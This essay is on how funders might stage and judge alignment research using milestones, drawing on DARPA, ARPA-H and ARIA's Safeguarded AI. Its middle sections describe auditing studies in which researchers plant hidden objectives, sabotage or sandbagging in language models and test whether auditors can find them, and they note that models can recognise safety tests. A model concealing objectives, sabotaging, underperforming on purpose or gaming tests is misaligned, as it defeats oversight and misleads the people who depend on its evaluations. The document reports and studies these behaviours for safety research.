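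We also can't tell from Fuchs's study which regime produced better research. Two of her four technologies received DARPA money in the mid-1990s and later reached commercial production. The other two received it under Tether and were still in development when she finished her interviews in 2008. Tether had also changed who got the money. The share going to universities fell by nearly half, and large established companies led most of the teams in the optical programme. One professor complained that the companies at a DARPA workshop were "all doing the same thing". Some people in industry thought the meetings helped competitors settle on a common direction. Such convergence could help an industry that needs compatible parts but harm a field that still needs rival approaches, and we can't tell how much of it came from the go/no-go reviews.

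DARPA's early years include a large failure as well as the ARPANET. Van Atta, Windham and Bonvillian (2019), in *Lessons from DARPA's Experience*, write that the agency's first assignments, in space, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests, had no well-defined path and required several approaches at once. Soon afterwards the agency took on Project AGILE, which spent about a decade looking for technology to help with counterinsurgency in Vietnam. They call AGILE "an ignominious failure" and say it failed because it tried to solve political problems with technology and lacked the discipline and clear management that people now associate with DARPA. They conclude that an agency has to set limits on an ambitious problem before working on it.

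Since AGILE had both faults, we can't say whether milestones would have saved it. They might only have led its staff to work on whatever they could count. AGILE is still a warning to anyone who cites the early ARPA as proof that talented people with loose instructions will solve the problem, because "make AI systems safe" is about as unbounded a goal as "defeat the insurgency".

### Signals that aren't metrics

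Current ARPA agencies have found room for two modes of research, which Frank and Brown (2024) describe in *How Advanced Research Project Agencies Pick Their Programs*, a RAND report based on discussions with experts. In exploitation mode, an agency pushes existing science and technology towards specific performance metrics or operational goals. In exploration mode, it looks for new knowledge and technologies that offer new ways to imagine and address its mission. By this description, much alignment research would count as exploration.

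However, Frank and Brown also describe "Goldilocks" problems, which lie at the frontier of current knowledge but can still give a clear signal of success or failure within a limited time. A signal can be clear without being a number. If a team trying to prove a theorem found a counterexample, for instance, its manager would know that the original plan had failed. This standard is easier to meet than the one Azoulay and colleagues set, but it would still exclude a project that could run for three years without producing any result that its supporters would count as a failure. Frank and Brown's report draws on experts' views, so it shows how people around the ARPAs think about choosing problems but not whether their choices work.

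Progress can also be measurable where researchers don't agree on methods. In *DARPA*, Ranka (2019), a programme manager at the agency from 2008 to 2013, gives the example of its races for self-driving vehicles. In the first race, in 2004, the best team completed 12 km of a 240 km route. Five teams finished the second race a year later. DARPA didn't need to know which sensors or software would work, because anyone could see how far a vehicle had gone. Ranka recommends metrics like this, which describe the capability a programme wants without specifying how to achieve it.

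Alignment lacks the finish line that would make a race an attractive way to organise research. An AI model may pass a safety test because it recognised the test, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety than completing a route is of a vehicle's ability to drive it.

Ranka believes strongly in metrics and says a programme isn't ready to start until its manager can answer all of Heilmeier's questions. But he also says metrics may change as the manager learns more about the problem. DARPA pays for small "seedling" projects before a programme begins, to gather enough evidence to move an idea "from disbelief to doubt". A seedling could also help a manager find out what to measure. Windham reports that DARPA's directors have disagreed about changing milestones. Some refuse to judge a project by its original milestones, which may have been unrealistic, while others make the manager get formal approval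 for any change.

### Russell's intelligible failure

Adam Russell, an anthropologist, helped to set up ARPA-H, the US health agency, in 2022. His essay in Issues in Science and Technology, cited earlier, defends ARPAs that lack immediate measures of progress. When he looked for advice on running the agency, he found plenty, much of it contradictory, such as to avoid the "false fail" but also kill lots of early ideas, and to stay agile but also build continuity. Russell proposes treating such advice as predictions about what makes an ARPA succeed, and then testing them. He includes his own advice, some of which he expects to be wrong.

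An agency can't test anything unless it learns from the programmes that don't work, and Russell calls a failure "intelligible" if the agency can learn from it. He separates technical failures, which an ambitious agency should expect, from mistakes such as carelessness or playing safe. Managers would record their predictions and later examine what went right and wrong. The agency could then check whether its successes and failures came from the same disciplined process. Russell warns that managers sometimes use Heilmeier's questions to justify a decision they have already made by instinct.

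Failures are harder to interpret when nobody knows how difficult the problem is. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides limited effort among them. Even a good approach takes longer to succeed on a harder problem, so a failure could mean either that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard.

An example with invented numbers shows how much knowing a problem's difficulty matters at a gate. Suppose half of all approaches are good and half of all problems are hard. In one year, a good approach works 80 per cent of the time on an easy problem and 10 per cent of the time on a hard one. A bad approach never works. If the manager knows the problem is easy, a failed year should cut her confidence in the team's approach from 50 to 17 per cent. If she doesn't know how hard the problem is, her confidence should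 fall only to 35 per cent.

Now suppose five teams try unrelated approaches to the same problem, and all fail. The chance that the problem is hard rises to 91 per cent, and the chance that any particular approach is good goes back up to 45 per cent. The manager may still want to end the programme, because even a good approach will probably take more years than she can pay for. But she shouldn't tell the teams that their ideas were bad, or discourage another funder from trying them with a longer timetable. If she records only "missed milestone" for each team, people who read the record won't learn that the approaches may still be good.

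In *Embracing Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the head of the Good Science Project replies to Russell and suggests separating three risks. A team may be unable to do the work, the idea may be technically impossible for now, or other people may not care about the result even if the work succeeds. The letter calls the last risk market risk and argues that a typical ARPA programme combines low market risk with high technical risk. Cheap batteries fit that description. In alignment, market risk is high for any result that one school values and another considers irrelevant, and technical success will not remove it.

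Russell's method only partly avoids the problem of measurement. If a manager gives a programme a 20 per cent chance of success, someone eventually has to say whether it succeeded. This is fairly easy if the programme aims to build a working device, but if it aims to make future AI systems safer, the judges could disagree for the same reasons as the researchers. The agency could ask narrower questions, such as whether a method will find a flaw that experts have deliberately hidden in a model. It would then learn how well its managers forecast those results, but not whether the results mattered.

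### What DARPA's successes can prove

Both sides cite DARPA's record, and both can find support in it because the agency's management style has varied so much. The ARPANET came from the 1960s, when management was permissive, and Have Blue, the experimental stealth aircraft, came from the 1970s, when Heilmeier was insisting on milestones. Neither project shows what would have happened under the other regime, and both are famous because they worked. Many less successful projects had equally talented managers and equally loose or strict rules, but few people write about them.

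Even a complete list of projects would take a long time to settle the question. Ranka says that typically five to ten DARPA programmes in a hundred meet their goals and pass to users, and Russell gives an unofficial range of 5 to 30 per cent. Suppose one agency's programmes succeed 10 per cent of the time and another's 5 per cent. If each runs 20 programmes, the worse agency will have at least as many successes as the better one about 39 per cent of the time. The most valuable successes are rarer still. Azoulay and colleagues call empirical evaluation of the model "elusive" for this reason, and their own conditions lack evidence, as does the advice Russell collected. They suggest that existing agencies vary the frequency of reviews and the length of projects, which would at least test gates directly.

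It also matters what an agency counts as a failure. The Learning Agency's *Lessons on ARPA “Failures”* quotes Christian Macedonia, a former DARPA manager, as saying that almost no DARPA programme fails scientifically, because they all achieve some results. In his view, a programme fails if an ordinary science agency could have achieved the same with the money. That standard is reasonable, but nobody can observe what the other agency would have done. Ranka says a programme fails when its manager does the job badly, for example by choosing poor metrics, not when the problem proves too hard. This protects managers who take honest risks, but it also makes it easy to describe any disappointing programme as a valuable lesson, unless the manager wrote down beforehand what she expected to learn.

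Milestones give outsiders some protection against this, which is perhaps the best argument for the strict view. Ranka compares a programme manager to the chief executive of a company and DARPA's directors to its board. The directors give her a lot of freedom, then judge her programme by the vision, metrics and deliverables she originally proposed. If she has no metrics, they have less to hold her to. She will probably leave within a few years, and Azoulay and colleagues note that a programme's failure won't necessarily affect her next job.

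DARPA's defenders answer that experts can hold each other to account. The agency has no separate evaluation office. According to Windham, its managers and their superiors judge projects continuously, formally review every programme annually, and move money away from work that isn't producing results. He thinks this works because the managers and directors are all technical experts who can recognise acceptable progress, and because Congress and the Defense Department can see that the agency does good work.

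Both of those supports would be weaker for an alignment agency. Its director and programme manager might belong to different schools, and the director might see no progress in a project the manager considers a success. Or they might belong to the same school and approve each other's projects for years. Outsiders would also have less reason to trust them, because the agency would lack DARPA's sixty-year record and protected position in defence. ARPA-E, which works in a more politically exposed field, already collects outside reviews that DARPA's managers don't need.

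### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides partly agree. Russell wants programmes to end as much as Azoulay and colleagues do, and Ranka insists on metrics but expects some of them to change. Nobody in this debate recommends giving a manager $30 million and no deadline to think about a large problem.

Azoulay and colleagues think a manager must have quantifiable goals before she starts, while Russell would let her start without an immediate measure. Russell's view seems more plausible for exploratory work, since the early ARPA took on problems with no clear path. But his approach requires much more from decision-makers, and most of the examples supporting it come from fields in which decision-makers shared a good deal of theory.

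For alignment, a gate may need agreed evidence more than measurable progress. The rate at which a model states falsehoods is measurable, but a researcher worried about deceptive AI could reject it as a reason to continue a project. Researchers who agree on little else might accept a counterexample to a theorem as a reason to stop, even though it isn't a measurement. A manager can use either kind of evidence if her director, her successor and the teams accept beforehand that it is relevant to the decision. She can seek that agreement for one programme at a time, even if the field never reaches it.

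## Which parts of alignment research can be measured?

How easily a manager can get that agreement depends on the project. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper, separates "crisp" research tasks from "fuzzy" ones. Experts reliably agree on the right answer to a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but reasonable experts may disagree on a fuzzy one, such as deciding what a study's results imply. The paper argues that alignment research involves more fuzzy tasks than ordinary AI research does, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves.

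A funder can sort alignment work into three classes. Some projects have a checkable result. For example, a team might search a model for a flaw that other researchers planted, and those researchers can check the answer. Other projects have only a contested proxy metric, a number that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. A benchmark score for deception is precise, but researchers disagree about how well it measures a model's honesty. Conceptual work, such as finding a sound way to combine uncertain evidence about safety, often has neither. One team may do all three kinds of work in a year, so the classes apply to milestones more than to teams.

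### Searching for a planted objective

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a particular problem, and other groups try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever reward models rate highly and to conceal this objective. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and it makes mistakes that a chatbot can exploit. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

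In his post *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks, the experiment's first author and a researcher at Anthropic, estimated that the model took eight to twelve person-months to build, though he thought he could now build a similar one in one and a half to three. The model had bad habits that followed from its objective but that nobody had directly trained into it, and auditors could fail even though they were free to use any technique. But Marks also listed ways the model was unrealistic. Its training data included documents that more or less stated the objective, so an auditor who found one had most of the answer. The unusual training had also made the model less coherent than a commercial one.

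A funder could use a game like this as a milestone. Researchers from rival schools could agree on whether a team had found the objective, even if they disagreed about whether the game matters. Judging how good the teams' methods were would be harder, because with only four teams, three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. The funder also couldn't repeat the game with the same people, because they would already know the answer.

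Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how the company avoided this problem by giving the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. They had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

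AuditBench provides many more games. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and used four combinations of training methods to make 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent.

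The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team whose milestone was to improve on ordinary chat could therefore pass comfortably or fail depending on which models the funder chose. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group best resembles future systems.

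This makes it hard to interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose a new model has a 20 per cent chance of having a hidden objective, and the auditors never raise false alarms. If their method catches 75 per cent of hidden objectives, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 6 per cent. If it catches only 22 per cent, the chance is still about 16 per cent. The calculation depends on how often the auditors find objectives that arise naturally, but they know only how often they find planted ones.

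There are reasons to expect that rate to be lower. Planting a behaviour changes a small part of the model in ways that other researchers have found easy to detect, while a problem that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Players in an auditing game also know that there is something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Anthropic included harmless models to test for false alarms. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. In another game, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could only chat with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

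Marks proposes also testing auditors on flaws that companies didn't plant, such as the excessive agreement with users (sycophancy) that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. These tests would answer the complaint that planted flaws are artificial. But they would cover only flaws that somebody had noticed, so they still couldn't show how many remain undetected.

### Training away ten known failures

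A funder might prefer to pay for fixing problems instead of finding them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do research on fixing problems by themselves. It used ten failures that other researchers had already studied widely: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

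For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU and received its scores on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

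Share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

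The agents improved the scores for all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap according to Anthropic's summary. For every failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and in most cases to Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. A funder who wants a benchmark milestone should therefore use several differently designed tests and keep at least one of them secret.

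Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. In its summary, Anthropic also compares the share of the deception gap closed by the agents, 85 per cent, with the 20 per cent closed by people, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

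The cost matters more to a funder than who won. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of computing for training. If agents can improve a benchmark score that cheaply, a funder shouldn't spend a year's grant on the same milestone. People may be more useful for building the tests, which still takes a lot of judgement.

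This kind of success also has to carry over to other settings. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an earlier study that Anthropic published in April 2026, used a task in which a weak model helps to train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model performed no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it performed as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and nine AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The agents' best method scored 0.47 on coding tasks they hadn't worked on, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Anthropic tested only one idea in that setting, so the result doesn't rule out success with others.

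The August study included a harder test of this kind. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the researchers used Petri both to choose the winning solution and to score it. They also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

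Even the secret benchmarks tested only the failures that Chen and colleagues had chosen. An agent that had worked on deception faced a new test of deception, so the result doesn't show that its method would prevent a kind of failure nobody has described. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise against without a benchmark, and that some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built one. The blog version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out the paper's qualifier "well-characterized", which makes the claim more accurate.

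Researchers also disagree about how much fixing a known failure matters. Marks imagines an alignment researcher who treats sycophancy and reward hacking as test cases for a general solution. If a method fixed only one of them, she would be glad to have it but wouldn't be sure it counted as progress on alignment. Chen and colleagues partly address this concern with a further experiment, in which their agents reduced all ten failures together in two much larger models. She could still object that ten familiar failures are a poor sample of what a more capable system might do.

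### Marks and Ngo on progress metrics

The auditing game has a checkable result, but its success rate becomes a contested proxy if researchers use it to measure progress in auditing as a whole. Marks proposed this use in his 2025 post. He wanted auditing researchers to see their job as building tools that help AI agents win more games on a standard set of test models.

Marks argued that other parts of machine learning already work this way. People who design neural network architectures try to reduce a standard measure of prediction error. The measure isn't perfect, but researchers broadly agree that reducing it is progress. Alignment researchers can't explain their goals so simply, which makes it hard to recruit newcomers or to tell which approaches deserve more money. The field ends up deferring to a few prominent people, who disagree with one another. Marks also complained that researchers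 can't easily tell whether to continue a project, and that often their only feedback is how people receive the finished paper.

Marks's example is model diffing, finding the differences between two versions of a model. A researcher might currently apply a technique to some models and judge whether the differences it reports look real. Marks suggests instead giving the technique to an auditing agent and measuring whether the agent gets better at discovering, say, that training on insecure code has made a model misbehave in other ways. He said this was the right kind of metric but wasn't ready to use, since at the time there was only one high-quality model for open-ended audits. He later helped write AuditBench, which supplies 56 models, though it's still unclear whether they resemble real cases.

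Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron in the comments. He argued that great science produces new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the ones they replace. He also thinks that alignment is a problem at all in large part because machine learning researchers chase numbers without seeking deep explanations. He thought Marks was steering alignment researchers away from the understanding they should be contributing.

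Ngo added that the bigger a discovery is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Predicting which biological puzzles natural selection could explain would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory itself. If physicists after Galileo had agreed to pursue a number, they wouldn't have known which one to choose, and he thinks they would have lost most of the progress that followed.

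Ngo was also happy with several things that Marks considered problems. He thinks newcomers should feel unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and that researchers should pursue different bets. In his view, a good scientist learns to judge her own work, and she gets constant feedback by testing whether her theories predict what happens. She doesn't need her peers to agree on a metric, and their insisting on one makes it harder for her to challenge accepted ideas. Ngo said that someone who already knows exactly which metrics to predict is doing engineering. He thinks some people should do that, but that they won't get far without a scientific foundation.

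Marks replied that a good way to prove an insight is to solve a problem that nobody else can. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did this in 1945, when they produced a larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. A researcher can choose the problem after having the insight, although Marks thought it even better if the field can specify good problems in advance. He accepted that a paradigm change might make such problems irrelevant. But he thought this was an objection to setting any concrete problem, whether or not it came with a number, and he asked Ngo what was wrong with auditing games in particular.

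Marks and Ngo both say that bad metrics are worse than no metrics, and Marks says he isn't asking the field to adopt metrics in general. Neither wants to judge research by how a paper is received, and both want researchers to test their ideas against something outside their own opinions. They disagree about whether anyone understands alignment well enough to choose a problem for others to work on. Marks thinks he understands auditing well enough to do so, while Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than optimise proxies that someone else designed.

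Ngo's account explains how a scientist could make a discovery without a metric, but it helps a funder less, because a programme manager can't see a researcher's private judgement and many researchers who trust their own judgement are wrong. His appeal to reality also helps less with future systems that nobody can test yet. The same difficulty undermines Marks's metric, because researchers can't check whether the test models resemble those systems. Marks has the better case when a project's stated aim is to build an auditing tool, but a team looking for a new theory of how AI systems form goals would have good reason to refuse his metric as a milestone.

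Other commenters accepted much of the proposal but questioned how to score it. Fabien Roger expected most techniques to succeed almost always or almost never against a given model, so he cared less about raising an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent than about finding a tool that obviously solves a case where others fail. AuditBench partly supports this. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and two of the tools raised that to 15 of 16. An average over all the models would hide a jump like this, so a manager should look at individual cases before deciding that a tool has failed.

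Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would differ too much from the ones he fears. Current systems are bad at keeping secrets, so auditors can often catch them by provoking them in conversation. He doesn't expect this to work on more dangerous systems. If he's right, a team could improve its success rate for years by refining techniques that fail on the systems where they are most needed.

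### What a year of conceptual work leaves to check

A programme manager might fund a team for a year to work out how to combine several pieces of evidence about whether an AI system is safe, which Bowkis and colleagues call the problem of aggregating correlated evidence. They want researchers to be able to estimate the chance that a system is pursuing a hidden objective, but they think the estimate could be badly wrong even if every individual study is correct.

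Suppose, for example, that the new model from earlier, which has a one in five chance of a hidden objective, takes five different safety tests. A safe model always passes, and a model with a hidden objective passes each test 20 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, passing all five lowers the chance of a hidden objective to about 1 in 12,500. But suppose all five rely on the assumption that the model can't tell when it is being tested. If the model has a hidden objective, there is a 10 per cent chance that this assumption is wrong, in which case it passes every test. Even if the overall pass rate on each test is still 20 per cent for a model with a hidden objective, the chance of a hidden objective after five passes is now about 1 in 41.

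After a year, the team might produce a method for estimating how much different tests share such weak points. An outside observer could check the mathematics and look for counterexamples. She could also try the method on models with planted objectives, by counting how often two audits miss the same model and comparing the count with the method's prediction. If the method failed badly on these models, its supporters would need to explain why.

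An observer couldn't check whether the team had thought of every important assumption that the tests share. She also couldn't tell whether 10 per cent was the right figure for a future system, because planted objectives might not reveal that system's weak points. Even after somebody built the system, one good or bad outcome wouldn't show whether an estimate of 1 in 41 had been reasonable. The parts she can check are useful, but the case for funding the project rests mainly on these judgments.

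If the team produced no method, the manager could not tell a bad idea from a hard problem, as in Wu's model. A clear account of why several approaches failed could be worth more than a weak method that passes a test on planted objectives, but reviewers would have to judge that for themselves.

Bowkis and colleagues count choosing which research directions deserve resources among the tasks that people are systematically bad at judging. A manager makes this kind of choice when she makes a go/no-go decision on conceptual work, so asking more experts may not help much if they all make the same mistake.

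### Is the field still preparadigmatic?

By 2026, parts of alignment research look much like what Kuhn called normal science. Researchers who want to reduce sycophancy or jailbreaks can improve on published techniques, measure their results on several benchmarks, and reasonably expect to succeed. AuditBench lets people compare auditing tools on the same models. Much of the field's labour also goes into practical work on current systems. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on "iterative alignment", adjusting models by optimising their outputs.

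The agents in the August 2026 study add only weak evidence that human researchers have converged on shared methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods the agents proposed used one published technique, and on power seeking 95 per cent used another. But all the agents ran on the same AI model, and those working on a given failure read the same survey. Researchers could mistake this kind of agreement for a paradigm, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI researchers built from the same model may make correlated mistakes.

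The argument for still calling alignment research preparadigmatic is that researchers don't agree on how all this work bears on the central problem. Arb Research's review lists the assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice, alongside critiques of the approach. The review links to about 800 items across many agendas, but Arb says it mostly captures work that is already easy to write a paper about, so it probably understates the conceptual disagreement. Marks opened his 2025 proposal by saying of alignment research that "we don't know what we're doing or how to tell if it's working". Bowkis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most of the field's research at any given moment could be correct or incorrect, and that researchers might be unable to tell which.

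"Preparadigmatic" now poorly describes work on known failures in current models, but it still fits the attempt to show that a system more capable than its overseers is safe. Auditing is somewhere in between, because it has shared tests and a scoring method, but researchers don't yet know whether success on planted flaws predicts success on natural ones. They could get some evidence by recording what their audits find before a model's release and comparing it with the problems users later discover. If tools that did well on planted flaws also found more of the natural ones, researchers from different schools would have better reason to accept the same milestones.

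## How have recent programmes staged alignment research?

Funders have begun to pay for alignment research in stages before researchers have agreed on milestones. The best-documented case is Safeguarded AI, a £59m ARIA programme that started in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. ARIA planned it around dated milestones and a competition for one very large award, then cancelled the award before choosing a winner. ARIA attributed the cancellation to faster progress in AI, not to a missed milestone.

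### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, the programme director, wanted to show that people could benefit from powerful AI systems without having to trust them. ARIA explained how in *Safeguarded AI* (April 2025), a call for proposals. Experts would write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid and specify which outcomes were unsafe. A powerful AI system in a secure environment would then produce a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller met the specification. A separate program would check the proof. ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

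ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. Teams in the tooling area, which ARIA first called "scaffolding", would build software for writing the models and specifications. A machine-learning organisation would adapt existing frontier AI models to help write them and to produce the controllers and proofs. Applications teams would test the results in fields such as energy, transport and healthcare.

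The areas depended on each other, so ARIA gave them a shared timetable. In May 2026, the machine-learning organisation would sign off the requirements for the tooling software. In July, ARIA would narrow the applications to between two and four areas. In September, the theorists in the tooling area would hand over a full specification of a new mathematical language. The tooling teams would finish their software by September 2027 and pass the code to the machine-learning organisation to maintain. The applications teams would deliver products or real pilot deployments by the end of 2027.

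A manager could check that each of these deliverables had arrived, and an expert could judge whether the software worked. But all the milestones concerned progress inside the programme, so the teams could meet every one and still build something nobody needed by 2027.

### One award of £18m, or none

ARIA wanted a single non-profit to do all the machine-learning work because the results could be dangerous if leaked or misused. Companies and universities couldn't host the work themselves, but they could set up an affiliated non-profit. Many applicants would therefore have to design a new organisation as well as a research plan. ARIA split the competition into two phases to let more teams develop a careful proposal and to reduce the risk of the large award.

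In the first phase, up to five teams would share £1m. Each team, with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, had three and a half months to write a full proposal. Teams could discuss their ideas at least twice with Dalrymple and the programme's scientific director, Yoshua Bengio. Teams that received no money could still enter the second phase, and ARIA warned applicants that it might fund nobody.

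ARIA's first stage produced plans rather than experiments. Teams could show that they understood the problem and knew how to run a secure organisation, but their proposals gave little evidence of whether the research would work. The imaginary battery team, by contrast, spent its first year testing how long its cells lasted, so its manager had results to judge at the gate.

ARIA opened the second phase in June 2025 with another call titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025) and set a deadline of 1 October. The winner would receive £18m for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants could write up to 40 pages about their organisation and up to 10 about their research. They also needed pledges of at least £3.6m from other funders, conditional on winning.

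Applicants would propose initial milestones, which ARIA would refine and finalise with the winner at the start of the project. The winner would report on progress and costs every quarter. ARIA also asked applicants to propose a quantitative metric for each of the four research objectives and measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did on it. Applicants then had to predict how much their work would change each number over two years, allowing for general progress in AI.

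This was a reasonable way to fund work whose methods nobody knew yet. ARIA encouraged applicants to list many research directions and expect to drop most of them, so the metrics would be tied to the objectives and the winner could change its methods freely. The request for predictions was also shrewd, because £18m would buy very little if commercial AI systems were going to reach the same numbers anyway.

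### How ARIA stopped

In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said he now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the capabilities that the £18m was meant to produce. He explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded his expectations.

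Dalrymple recalled in the interview that the decision came close to the application deadline. He told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said he hadn't realised he could depart from the selection process at that point. He quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call.

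ARIA next changed the applications area. It had planned a second call for teams working on physical systems such as energy networks and supply chains, but in 2026 it announced on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the call wouldn't go ahead. The area was based on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI systems openly available, in which case a gatekeeper would have offered others a safer way to use them. ARIA wrote that the pace of AI progress had falsified this hypothesis, and it moved the area's main focus to cybersecurity.

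Teams already working on applications kept their funding until their projects' scheduled end. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. A team could do all this well and still lose the chance to compete for the next stage of funding. ARIA said it might extend a few projects that had made "exceptional progress" and would contact those teams directly. It published no measure of exceptional progress, so the decision remained at the programme team's discretion.

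Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser and Ammann replaced him as director, while Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18m into tooling and reduced the programme to two areas, tooling and applications. She also dropped one of the programme's original political aims, which was to build international agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. She judged that timely agreement had become less likely, and chose instead to make society more resilient, beginning with software that attackers can't break into.

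### A good decision about a bad forecast

Supporters of the ARPA model could reasonably cite this as a success. A programme director changed his mind, and a few people stopped an £18m award after a short series of conversations. A panel told to choose the best applicant might well have made the award. ARIA honoured the contracts it had already signed and had a use for the money elsewhere in the programme.

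Splitting the competition into phases also helped. If ARIA had made the large award in April 2025, it would have had to end a running project or continue one it no longer believed in. The first phase used at most £1m, so it was worth paying for if it gave ARIA a better than 1 in 18 chance of avoiding an £18m mistake. (This assumes that delay did no harm and that ARIA couldn't have recovered any money by ending the award early.) However, the proposals don't seem to have changed Dalrymple's mind. He cited the progress of commercial models, which he could have watched without paying anyone to write a proposal, so the first phase was useful mainly because it delayed the large award.

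Applicants had to plan a new organisation, recruit staff and persuade other funders to pledge millions of pounds, and most of that work was useful only if they won. A field with few strong teams can't sustain many competitions like this one.

The critics think ARIA planned the whole programme around a poor forecast. By Dalrymple's account, the surprises began a full year earlier, before ARIA opened either phase of the competition. ARIA had asked applicants to allow for rapid AI progress. It could have done the same in its own plans before the April call, and perhaps saved the teams a summer's work. Two other assumptions also failed within about two years: that companies might keep high-risk systems closed, and that governments might agree on gatekeepers in time.

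None of the programme's milestones would have revealed these problems. Milestones help a funder judge a project's chance of success, but faster AI progress reduced the value of succeeding. If the machine-learning work had been worth £100m if successful, with a 30 per cent chance of success, an £18m award would have returned £30m on average. But if commercial models were going to supply 90 per cent of that value anyway, even a team that was certain to succeed would have added only £10m, less than the award itself.

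So the decision seems sound if Dalrymple's new forecast is right, and there is some evidence for it. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites a benchmark on which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs and prove that they met a given specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in one programming language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. These results support the forecast about producing proofs, but they are weaker evidence that the same models will soon be good at modelling an electricity grid accurately, which was also part of the cancelled work.

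A false stop would be hard to detect, but ARIA could partly check for one by running the applicants' proposed tests on new commercial models each year. If the models fell far short in 2027, that would suggest ARIA gave up on the work too early.

The cancellation also left a gap in ARIA's programme, because the machine-learning organisation would have approved the requirements for the tooling software and later maintained its code. Ammann now lists long-term maintenance of the tools among the programme's open questions. Stopping one part of a tightly connected programme can remove something the other parts need, even when the decision is right.

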